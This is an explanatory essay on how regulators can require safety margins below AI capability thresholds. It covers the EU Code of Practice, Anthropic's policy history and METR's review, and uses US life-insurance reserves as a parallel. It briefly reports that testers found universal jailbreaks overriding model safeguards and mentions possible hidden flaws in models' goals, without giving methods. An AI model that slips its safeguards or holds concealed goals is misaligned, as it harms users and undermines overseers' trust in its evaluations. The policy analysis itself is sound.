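# Prescribed formulas or principles-based judgment: how to regulate AI safety margins

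## What a safety margin is and two ways to require one

A safety margin is the gap that a firm must keep between its estimate of a risk and the level of that risk that society judges unacceptable. Engineers, bankers and insurers all use them. If the heaviest traffic on a bridge will probably weigh 40 tonnes, the engineer designs for a good deal more, because the traffic estimate may be wrong, the steel may be weaker than certified, and lorries may get heavier. A regulator can require a margin in two ways. It can set the same margin for every firm, or it can state the aim and leave each firm to work out and defend its own.

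Governments now face that choice for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks that set out their tests, safeguards and capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to run a cyberattack on a well-defended target from start to finish, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The margin is how far below the threshold a new model's test results must be before the developer treats the model as safely below it.

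### Risk models and conservatism

The estimate comes from a risk model, a calculation of how likely and how severe a harm is. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modeling into scenario building, which traces the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They complain that most published estimates for AI measure only what an AI model can do. A risk model should take capability scores as an input and express its output in units of harm.

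Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show what a fuller calculation looks like for cyberattacks. For each route of attack they multiply three quantities:

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from one success. They calculate the harm with and without help from AI, then add up the differences over all routes to get the harm that AI contributes. Where an attack has several stages that must all succeed, P is the product of the chances at each stage, so small errors in those chances compound. In an invented example, an analyst puts each of five stages at 80 percent, which makes P 33 percent. If the true figure at each stage is 90 percent, P is 59 percent, and the estimate of harm was too low by almost half. The calculation is anchored to an estimate of worldwide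 cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Anterola and colleagues describe their other parameters as illustrative. For biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

A firm can add a safety margin to its best estimate of a risk, or it can build caution into the risk model by choosing assumptions worse than its best estimate, such as an attacker with more money and patience than most attackers have. The second practice is called conservatism. Both can serve the same purpose, but someone who sees only the final figure cannot tell how much caution went into it. Touzet and colleagues surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that uses of risk models ranged from conservative design margins to plain best estimates.

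### What the margin must cover in AI

Tests can understate what an AI model is able to do if elicitation, the effort to draw out the most it can do, is weak. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI models, measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave AI models far more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, than evaluators usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points (± 11.0) on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and 11.9 points (± 10.4) on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic fields. It added about 0.3 points on a software engineering benchmark and a medical one.

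Some of these gains may be overstated. The FrontierMath sample held only 12 problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam the gain fell to 8.3 points when nobody told the AI model whether its answers were right. But the techniques were deliberately simple, so a determined user might get more, and on a set of 71 hacking exercises all ten AI models were still improving when the budget ran out. The gains also varied so much that it is hard to set a single margin. An allowance of 12 points would be about right on two of these benchmarks and far too large on two others. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method describes only a test set-up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some faults may appear only in real use, so better testing before release would not catch everything.

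An AI model's capability can also grow after release. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that people apply to a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. They estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. For most of the techniques it was more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty times. One small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools beat GPT-3 at factual, mathematical and date questions, although GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much computation to train. Adapting a model typically cost less than 1 percent as much as training it. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and put little weight on any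 single figure, and many of the gains held only in a narrow domain. But the low cost means that many people besides the developer can add capability. They therefore suggested a safety margin, which they called a "safety buffer", under which protective measures start at a level of capability below the one currently thought hazardous.

The remaining source of error is the safeguards. A developer may accept a dangerous capability because filters and refusals keep users away from it, so the risk estimate depends on how well those safeguards hold. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI reports that its testers found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override the safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tried, though the search took more and more expert time on some AI models. Safeguards also differ greatly between developers. In *Introducing the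 AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports attacking four leading AI models under identical conditions. Two held against everything it tried, and the other two gave way at a small fraction of the cost.

### Formulas, principles and the ground between

A prescribed formula, such as "keep 25 points below the threshold", fixes the margin, or the inputs and method that produce it, so that every firm calculates it the same way. A principles-based requirement states the aim and leaves the firm to decide and justify how to meet it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, takes this approach by calling for a margin that is "appropriate" to the risk and takes account of all three sources of error.

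Few real regimes rely wholly on one approach. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) treat the two as ends of a spectrum, on which a regulator can place each requirement separately and move it as knowledge improves. A duty to make AI systems safe and secure is near the principles end, while a duty to test for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol is near the rules end. A regulator could prescribe the test and leave the margin to judgment, or do the reverse.

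Legal theory has an older account of the same contrast. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court or an agency gives a standard its content afterwards, for example by deciding whether a driver's speed was reasonable for the road.

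Rules usually take more work to write than standards, because the lawmaker has to settle the matter in advance. Standards take more work to apply, because each person must guess what the adjudicator will later decide, and the adjudicator must then work out the answer in each case. A rule therefore saves the most work where many people face the same question. The chairs who drafted the Commission's chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, so the saving from settling the question once is modest, and the argument for a formula needs other support. Kaplow offers some, arguing that where people can easily learn what a rule requires, they follow the law more closely than they would under a standard whose content is decided later. Under a standard, a finding that a developer's margin was too thin may come when millions of people are already using the AI model.

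Kaplow also separates timing from detail, a distinction he restated in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). "Twenty-five points for every AI model" is a prescribed formula, and so is a long schedule in which the margin varies with the type of harm, the token budget of the test and the form of release. The crude version will stop some harmless AI models and let some dangerous ones through, but a regulator can address that by adding detail. If nobody yet knows which numbers to write into the schedule, the problem is timing, and adding detail won't solve it.

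Regulated internal modelling combines prescribed rules with the firm's own judgment. The firm calculates its requirement with its own risk model, but a supervisor approves the risk model, reviews how the firm uses it and may impose rules on it. One common rule is a floor, a prescribed minimum that the requirement cannot fall below. US life insurers now calculate part of their reserves, the money they must hold today against later claims, in roughly this way. This is stricter than a bare principle, which a firm might try to satisfy with a written argument and no calculation.

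### An invented example

In this invented example, a test scores AI models for some dangerous ability on a scale of 0 to 100, and the danger line is 60. The score measures ability without safeguards, so the margin has to allow for testing that doesn't bring out a model's full ability, gains in ability after the test, and other errors in the estimate, but not for safeguard failures.

A developer's first AI model scores 40. A prescribed margin of 25 brings the figure compared with the line to 65, so the AI model fails. Under regulated internal modelling, the developer uses its own risk model, which adds 6 points for weak elicitation, 5 for later gains and 6 for error. The total is 57, so the AI model passes.

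Its second AI model scores 48. With the same allowances it reaches 65 and fails. The developer goes back to its risk model and cuts the allowances to 3, 3 and 5. This brings the total to 59, and the second AI model passes too.

| | Score | Prescribed margin of 25 | Developer's first allowances (6 + 5 + 6) | Trimmed allowances (3 + 3 + 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI model | 40 | 65, fails | 57, passes | – |
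| Second AI model | 48 | 73, fails | 65, fails | 59, passes |

The first AI model shows the appeal of internal modelling. If the developer's allowances are right, the formula needlessly kept from the public a product that had 3 points to spare after every known source of error. The second shows the danger of internal modelling, because the developer wanted a pass and brought the figure down from 65 to 59 although nothing about the AI model had changed.

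The developer may have found those points honestly. If it had rerun the test with a much larger token budget, it would have good reason to halve its allowance for weak elicitation. But a developer trying to meet a launch date could enter the same 3 without that evidence. It could even have kept all three allowances and changed how it combined them. Adding 6, 5 and 6 assumes that all three errors occur at full size at once. A statistician who assumed the errors were independent and equally likely to fall in either direction would take the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 9.8, and the second AI model would pass at 57.8. This method would look respectable in a technical appendix, but it is a poor one here because weak elicitation and later gains both push true capability above the score.

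The first AI model's pass is also less secure than it looks. If the invented scale behaved like the two benchmarks on which McFadyen and colleagues found gains of about 12 points, the allowance for weak elicitation should be 12 instead of 6, and the model's total would be 63, above the danger line of 60. The second AI model would reach 60 before any allowance for later gains or error. The formula would have stopped both models, but its margin of 25 is also an estimate, which the regulator made once for everybody. If the regulator had chosen 10, both would have passed.

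Disagreement about the two regimes comes down to three issues, and those 6 points illustrate all of them. One is gaming, which means choosing data, methods or structures to lower a requirement without lowering the risk. Schuett and colleagues favour starting from principles, yet they assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. A formula leaves less room for gaming but does not eliminate it, because a developer that tests half-heartedly can still report a score of 40 where a serious effort would have found 50.

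Regulator capacity also matters. A regulator needs no expertise to check that 40 plus 25 exceeds 60, but judging whether 3 points is a fair allowance for weak elicitation takes people who could have run the test themselves. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators currently have limited expertise and access to information.

The last is opacity, the difficulty outsiders have in checking the estimate. Anterola and colleagues point out that developers often rely on private tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether an AI model has crossed a threshold. An outsider may see the 59 but not the 65. Even a supervisor with every document would be checking a calculation about something that nobody fully understands. Developers do not design an AI model part by part; training produces its inner workings, and developers can explain little of how its abilities arise.

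## How AI safety margins are required today

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. These are currently models trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can meet the duties by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or by another method they can defend. The Code's chapter on safety and security includes a clause on safety margins. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier AI.

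### The margin clause in the EU Code

Under Measure 4.1 of the text that the European Commission published, the developer itself sets the levels from which a safety margin is measured, by defining risk tiers for each danger it has identified. The tiers must be measurable and must describe what an AI model can do, though the developer may add other criteria, such as the model's tendency to misbehave. At least one tier must be above the level that the model has reached, so that there is always a higher tier to keep a margin from. In its safety framework, the developer justifies the tiers, outlines the safeguards it would need at each one, and estimates when it will first have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far.

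The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, for each danger separately and for all of them together. Reaching a tier does not rule out a release, because the developer can add the safeguards for that tier and assess the risk again. Each decision must include a safety margin.

The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and must reflect "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. Most of the Commission's examples are the errors described in the previous section: AI models that improve after the test, tests that fail to elicit a model's full capabilities, and safeguards that people circumvent or switch off. Another example is the historical accuracy of similar assessments. This amounts to back-testing, which compares a risk model's past predictions with what happened. For example, if a developer's last three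 test results each turned out to be 5 points too low, it would have good reason to allow at least 5 points on the next one.

The clause contains no number and no method for calculating one. A developer may give each source of error its own allowance or cover them all with a single figure. With separate allowances, it also chooses how to combine them, and in the earlier invented example that choice alone changed the total by 7 points. The margin need not be a number, because Measure 3.4 lets the developer express its estimate of risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Since one word can't be subtracted from another, the margin then consists of an argument that the AI model is comfortably below the tier.

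Where a developer does use numbers, it controls both sides of the comparison. If $s$ is the test score, $m$ the margin and $T$ the tier, the AI model stays below the tier when

$$s + m < T, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s < T - m$$

Only the difference between tier and margin affects the outcome. Suppose one developer sets a tier of 60 and a margin of 17, which gives a cut-off of 43, while another sets a tier of 70 and a margin of 25, which gives a cut-off of 45. The second developer has the wider margin, but an AI model scoring 44 would pass its test and fail the first developer's. Comparing only the margins would therefore wrongly suggest that the second developer's test is stricter.

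The Code constrains these choices only through qualitative requirements. Tiers and margin must both be appropriate, the developer must justify its tiers, and its tests must be at least state of the art. Signatories also accept the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. If the regulator thought a cut-off of 45 too generous, it would have to base its case on those requirements.

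### Acting on the result and reporting it

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go on developing, selling or using an AI model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment before going further. The requirement to act on foreseeable risks creates something like a second margin, measured in time rather than points.

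The developer must then explain its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Under Measure 7.2, it must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including "details of the safety margins incorporated", and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

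In the same report, the developer must also describe how it elicited the AI model's abilities and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can use this material to check the margin. For example, an official who doubts a 3-point allowance for weak elicitation can start by examining the elicitation method instead of the developer's conclusion.

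The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the AI model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may take up to 15 more business days, but must still hand over the justification of its margins at once. The procedure does not require the AI Office to approve the margin before release. Regulated internal modelling normally includes such approval, so the Code is closer to a bare principle with a duty to report.

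After release, a developer must still update the report if something materially undermines its justification, such as a serious incident, better testing methods, or an increase in the computation the AI model uses to answer. An increase in computation would include the larger token budgets that McFadyen and colleagues tried. For its most capable AI models, the developer must also send a new report at least every six months unless little has changed.

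The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year after they took effect. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan 2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By October critics were complaining about the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

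The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) suggests how the Code's vaguer terms may become more specific. It interprets the duty to decide who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, based on the duty's wording, purpose and surrounding law. It also draws on practices from other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist. Guidance like this makes a principle somewhat more like a rule without changing the text. Similar guidance would be harder to write for the margin clause, because other industries have long experience of dividing responsibility between a board and a risk officer, but none of deciding how far a hacking score should stay below a capability threshold.

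### How Anthropic adopted a number and dropped it

Developers began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, before the Code existed, and twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Every framework METR studied in its first comparison, in 2024, included capability thresholds.

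Anthropic's first framework also had a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer in "effective compute" between its current AI models and the next threshold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation, so it rises ninefold if a developer triples both its computation and the efficiency of its algorithms. The buffer meant that an AI model should still be short of the threshold after a sixfold scale-up. This kind of margin covers growth in ability directly, but it depends on a forecast of how much a scale-up would improve the model's abilities.

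Anthropic removed the buffer in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to predict with confidence how large the buffer should be. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that some tests left out basic elicitation techniques. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

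The episode counts against formulas in one respect, because Anthropic had full access to its own AI models and had chosen the number itself, yet could not tell whether it was keeping to it. The episode also shows how easily a developer can replace a number with a judgment when nobody outside has to agree. Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement for an affirmative case that its AI models were "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. It also changed the trigger for comprehensive tests to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. The time limit had been three months, which Anthropic found pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly.

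Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, is even further from a formula and states no buffer. For each capability threshold, it describes the "strong argument" that a developer should be able to make, for example that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the AI model. Anthropic presents these standards as recommendations for the whole industry and declines to commit to meeting them unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

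Under earlier, stricter versions of the policy, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its remaining commitment to delay depends mostly on competitors. For instance, Anthropic will delay if it has a highly capable AI model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The policy requires a risk report every three to six months and an extra analysis whenever Anthropic releases a significantly more capable AI model.

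Those reports also rely heavily on verbal ratings. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describe the chance of a severe hidden flaw in its AI models' goals as "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known flaws as "low". Readers can agree or disagree with these ratings, but they cannot measure how far "low" is from unacceptable.

### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

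One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, includes a number. Anthropic considers it met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at double the fastest extended rate from before AI contributed much to the work. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than the required factor of 2. METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Privately, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

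METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from AI models at the time were low, but concludes that the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. The central estimate of the pace of AI research was 1.97, 1.5 percent below the threshold of 2. A 2 percent allowance for error would have put the estimate over the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. The public statement was accurate about the central estimate, but Anthropic had applied no margin to it.

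Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's review. In a filing of 10 November, it reported that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future AI models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released AI model did not meet the threshold. Acting on a forecast before the measurements arrive serves part of the purpose of a margin, although the policy lets Anthropic decide when a forecast is strong enough. Cotra (2026) had already argued from the public evidence, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the company was past the threshold. The policy also lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. On 30 November, it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced AI models so that safety measures could keep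 up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### How the published frameworks compare

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares Measure 4.1 with the main developers' frameworks, including version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) systematically compares the frameworks of twelve companies.

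The team, from the organisation SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria that it had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores came with supporting quotations, the reasoning behind it and a suggestion for improvement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The team calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 percent.

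| Area of risk management | Median score | Score with the best practice of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation (tolerances and thresholds) | 17% | 39% |

Margins belong to the last row, where the best practices combined score only 39 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, while the analysis of AI risk may need methods that are still being developed. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. This is a serious obstacle to setting a margin, because a margin is measured from a defined level of unacceptable risk.

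The scores measure only whether a company has made a written commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Another team might also have scored some criteria differently. Low scores are to be expected because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that scored 34 percent. The finding on wording is more reliable, since anyone can check in the documents that most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development.

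The Commission's margin clause also depends on the word "appropriate", as does a template that METR (2025) drew up to help developers satisfy both the EU Code and Californian law. The template's entry on margins reads "Includes appropriate safety margins".

### Disclosure in US law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish details of their efforts to prevent public safety risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Each developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments before deploying a powerful new AI model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law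 requires these disclosures but lets developers set their own safety margins.

SB 53 can enforce only the margins that developers write down. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company that promised to stay 25 points below a threshold would clearly break its promise at 20, while one that promised an appropriate margin could defend almost any figure. The penalty therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep numbers out of the framework, which makes it harder for a regulator to learn about margins. According to Anthropic's announcement, the document it wrote for SB 53 is separate from its voluntary policy and has its own system of capability tiers, so the voluntary policy does not show what the company is legally bound to do.

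New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also builds on developers' own frameworks. *New York RAISE Act*, an article in The Paypers (November 2026), reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and is similar, but will later require independent audits. Both laws require disclosure and let developers choose their own margins.

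The federal framework of 2026 is voluntary, so it requires neither a safety margin nor disclosure. It grew out of an executive order in June that called for developers to let the government examine their most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice, because that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models. Officials could use that power to apply a margin of their own. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

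## How life insurance reserves moved from formulas to company models

For most of the last century, state law set every US life insurer's safety margin by formula, the opposite of the approach in today's AI laws. The margin is the amount by which an insurer's reserve for future claims exceeds its best estimate of those claims. It lets the insurer survive more deaths or poorer investment returns than it expected. Insurers began using their own risk models to calculate part of the required reserve for ordinary life policies only in 2017.

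### One formula for every insurer

A life insurer needs a reserve because premiums usually stay level while the risk of death rises with age. Suppose 1,000 customers each buy a two-year policy that pays $100,000 on death, and a mortality table predicts two deaths in the first year and four in the second. Ignoring interest, claims will total $600,000, so each annual premium has to be about $300. In the first year the insurer collects $300,000 and pays out $200,000. In the second it will collect about $300,000 and pay out $400,000, so it must hold about $100,000 from the first year as a reserve. This amount equals expected future claims minus expected future premiums.

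If the table predicted five deaths in the second year instead of four, the premium in the calculation would rise to about $350 and the reserve to about $150,000. Regulators can therefore build in a margin implicitly by prescribing a table that predicts more deaths than they expect. Prescribing a low interest rate has a similar effect, because insurers invest their reserves until claims fall due. The lower the return an insurer may assume, the more it must hold now. A claim of $1,000 due in 20 years requires $554 today at 3 percent and $415 at 4.5 percent.

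New York's reserve law, published by the New York State Senate as *Valuation of insurance policies and contracts*, leaves insurers little to decide. For ordinary life policies, it prescribes a mortality table from 1941, 1958 or 1980, depending on when the policy was issued. The interest rate is 3 percent for policies issued before 1966 and rises in steps to 4.5 percent for those issued from 1979. Since 1982 the rate has depended on the calendar year of issue. Two insurers with identical policies therefore had the same minimum reserve, however much their customers and investments differed.

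The formula system left a little room for judgment. From the end of 1994, New York required each insurer's actuary to give a yearly opinion on whether the reserves were adequate, given the assets behind them. An actuary who thought they were inadequate could add to the minimum, but no opinion could reduce the reserve below it.

In *An Overview of a Principle-Based Approach to Reserves & Capital* (2010), the American Academy of Actuaries, which represents the US profession in public policy, explained why prescribed formulas had worked for decades. Insurers held plain investments and sold similar policies with basic features, so one set of assumptions suited nearly all of them, and regulators could easily check the result. The assumptions were also so cautious that reserves far exceeded what a typical company's risks called for. That excess made a crude formula tolerable because it covered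 even insurers whose customers were less healthy than average. But most companies were holding money they didn't expect to need, and the cost of doing so grew when regulators tightened the formulas.

### Regulation XXX and Guideline AXXX

In the United States, the states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model laws for them to adopt. In January 2000 the NAIC adopted a model rule, known in the industry as Regulation XXX, aimed at term insurance. Term insurance covers a fixed period, often 20 years at a level premium, and many policies let the customer continue afterwards at a far higher premium. Under the older reserving method, an insurer could count those later premiums toward its claims in the first 20 years, although few customers would stay to pay them.

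Regulation XXX ended that practice by splitting a policy's life into consecutive segments. The premiums in each segment must cover that segment's claims, so premiums due after year 20 no longer reduce the reserve for the first 20 years. The version published by the Georgia Office of the Commissioner of Insurance prescribes the 1980 mortality tables for all the calculations.

Guideline AXXX followed in January 2003 for universal life insurance with secondary guarantees. A universal life customer pays into an account from which the insurer deducts the cost of cover each month, and the cover normally ends when the account is empty. A secondary guarantee keeps the cover in force after that if the customer has met a condition, such as paying a stated total in premiums. A reserve based only on the account balance would therefore miss the insurer's liability on policies that are still valid after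 the account is empty.

Both rules addressed real gaps, but insurers argued that they set reserves too high. In *Insurance Securitizations* (2007), Stern, Rosenblatt, Nadell and colleagues reported that many underwriters, actuaries and accountants would call the additional XXX reserves redundant. Insurers' accounts for investors show much lower reserves on the same policies, closer to the claims they expect. The Wharton School economist Harrington (2014) describes the view that the revised rules made many insurers report reserves well above the economic value of what they owed. Insurers gain from lower reserves, so their complaint alone proves little, but their next steps show that the cost was large enough to be worth avoiding.

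### Captives and shadow insurance

An insurer can pay another company, a reinsurer, to take over some of its liabilities, and may then deduct them from its own reserve. A captive reinsurer belongs to the same corporate group as the insurer, so the deal moves the liabilities from one set of books to another while the risk stays in the group. South Carolina passed a law in 2002 that let life insurers set up captives for this purpose, and 25 other states eventually adopted a version of it. Vermont required a captive to have only $250,000 of equity and let it count a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay on demand, as an asset.

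Koijen and Yogo (2016), in *Shadow Insurance*, built a simple model of the attraction. The law makes an insurer hold $1 + \rho$ dollars for every dollar of claims it expects, and a captive $1 + \hat{\rho}$ dollars, where $\hat{\rho}$ is smaller than $\rho$. If the insurer moves liabilities worth $B$ to the captive, the group frees

$$(\rho - \hat{\rho}) \times B$$

If the formula adds 80 cents to each dollar of expected claims and the captive's rules add 10 cents, moving $100 million of expected claims to the captive frees $70 million for new policies or shareholders. The group still owes its customers the same amount. An insurer can therefore use a captive to game the formula without changing any of its assumptions.

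Koijen and Yogo defined shadow insurance as business that life insurers passed to reinsurers in their own group that had no credit rating and were not authorised in the insurer's home state. It grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. Only 78 companies used it and 443 did not, but those 78 had 48 percent of the market. They passed 2 cents of every dollar insured to these reinsurers in 2002 and 25 cents in 2012. By 2012 the MetLife group's flagship company had moved a net $39.1 billion off its books, nearly three times its capital, while the whole group passed only $5.7 billion to outsiders.

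Those totals include annuities, which Regulation XXX and Guideline AXXX do not cover, so the rules cannot explain all of the growth. The timing suggests they were a cause of the growth in life reinsurance. Reinsurance of life policies within groups, including deals with rated or authorised affiliates, rose from $36 billion to $375 billion over the same ten years, while annuity deals barely grew until the financial crisis. Tax was another motive, since by 2012 insurers were sending 46 percent of all in-group reinsurance to Bermuda, Barbados and the Cayman Islands.

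States had a reason to help, because hosting captives brings jobs and tax revenue. If a captive fails, its liabilities go back to the insurer and, if the insurer also fails, to the guarantee funds of the states where the customers live. The host state also keeps the captive's accounts confidential, even from regulators in those other states.

Koijen and Yogo estimated that without shadow insurance, the average company using it would charge about 10 percent more, and the industry would sell $6.8 billion less life insurance a year, or 7 percent of the market. They also estimated that if captives had no real capital of their own and held the same mix of risks as their parents, the average company using shadow insurance would be 3.5 times as likely to default within ten years as its published figures implied. Under the same assumptions, expected losses across the industry would be $14.4 billion,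 about a quarter of what the states' guarantee funds could pay.

The assumption of no capital had some support. Iowa published the accounts of eight captives, whose combined equity in 2014 was minus $2.7 billion under the rules for ordinary insurers. But those rules include the XXX and AXXX reserves that insurers called redundant, so a captive could have large negative equity by that measure and still hold enough for the claims it expected. The Iowa figures show that much of the prescribed margin had gone, but not that customers would go unpaid. Koijen and Yogo concluded that public data could not settle whether captives were offsetting an excessive requirement or adding to expected losses.

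Either answer counts against the formula. If the reserves were excessive, customers of insurers that followed the rule were paying for protection they didn't need. If the reserves were about right, many of the largest insurers had stopped holding them, though their public accounts still appeared to show the full reserve the formula required.

New York's Department of Financial Services criticized the practice in June 2013. It had investigated 80 insurers and found that 17 had shifted $48 billion of claims to affiliates elsewhere, according to the Associated Press' *New York faults 17 life insurers for shifting risk* (2013). The report cited no case of a customer going unpaid. The department had stopped approving such deals in October 2011.

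The NAIC took a softer approach nationally with Guideline 48, which took effect in January 2015. Until then, each company calculated for itself how much of an AXXX reserve was "economic" and how much was redundant (Bucich, Rahil and Shaw, 2015). Guideline 48 replaced the company's own split with a standard method for deciding how much of the reserve must be backed by strong assets. That method is principles-based, according to the NAIC's *Life Insurance Reserve Review*, so regulators applied the new approach to captives two years before it became the general rule. Insurers have kept moving liabilities, and in 2025 the NAIC adopted another guideline to test reserves on business sent offshore. *US life insurers brace for new NAIC tests on offshore reserves* (Araullo, 2025) describes how insurers are preparing.

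### What the actuaries proposed

The American Academy of Actuaries had meanwhile drafted a replacement for the formulas. Its *Requirements for Principles-Based Reserves for Life Products* (2007) begins with a best estimate of each uncertain quantity, such as the death rate, chosen so that the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. The actuary then adjusts this estimate by a margin, in whichever direction raises the reserve. The margin must be larger when the estimate is more uncertain. The result is a "prudent" estimate whose conservatism is visible, whereas the old tables hid it.

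The draft let an insurer use its own data only where it had some control over the risk and enough data to be credible. Insurers choose which applicants to accept, so they could use their own death records, blended with a prescribed table. More extensive records got more weight. Suppose the table predicts 10 deaths a year in a group and the insurer's records suggest 8. If the records get a weight of 60 percent, the best estimate is 8.8 deaths, and a 5 percent margin raises it to 9.24. The draft kept prescribed assumptions or methods for market interest rates, which no insurer controls.

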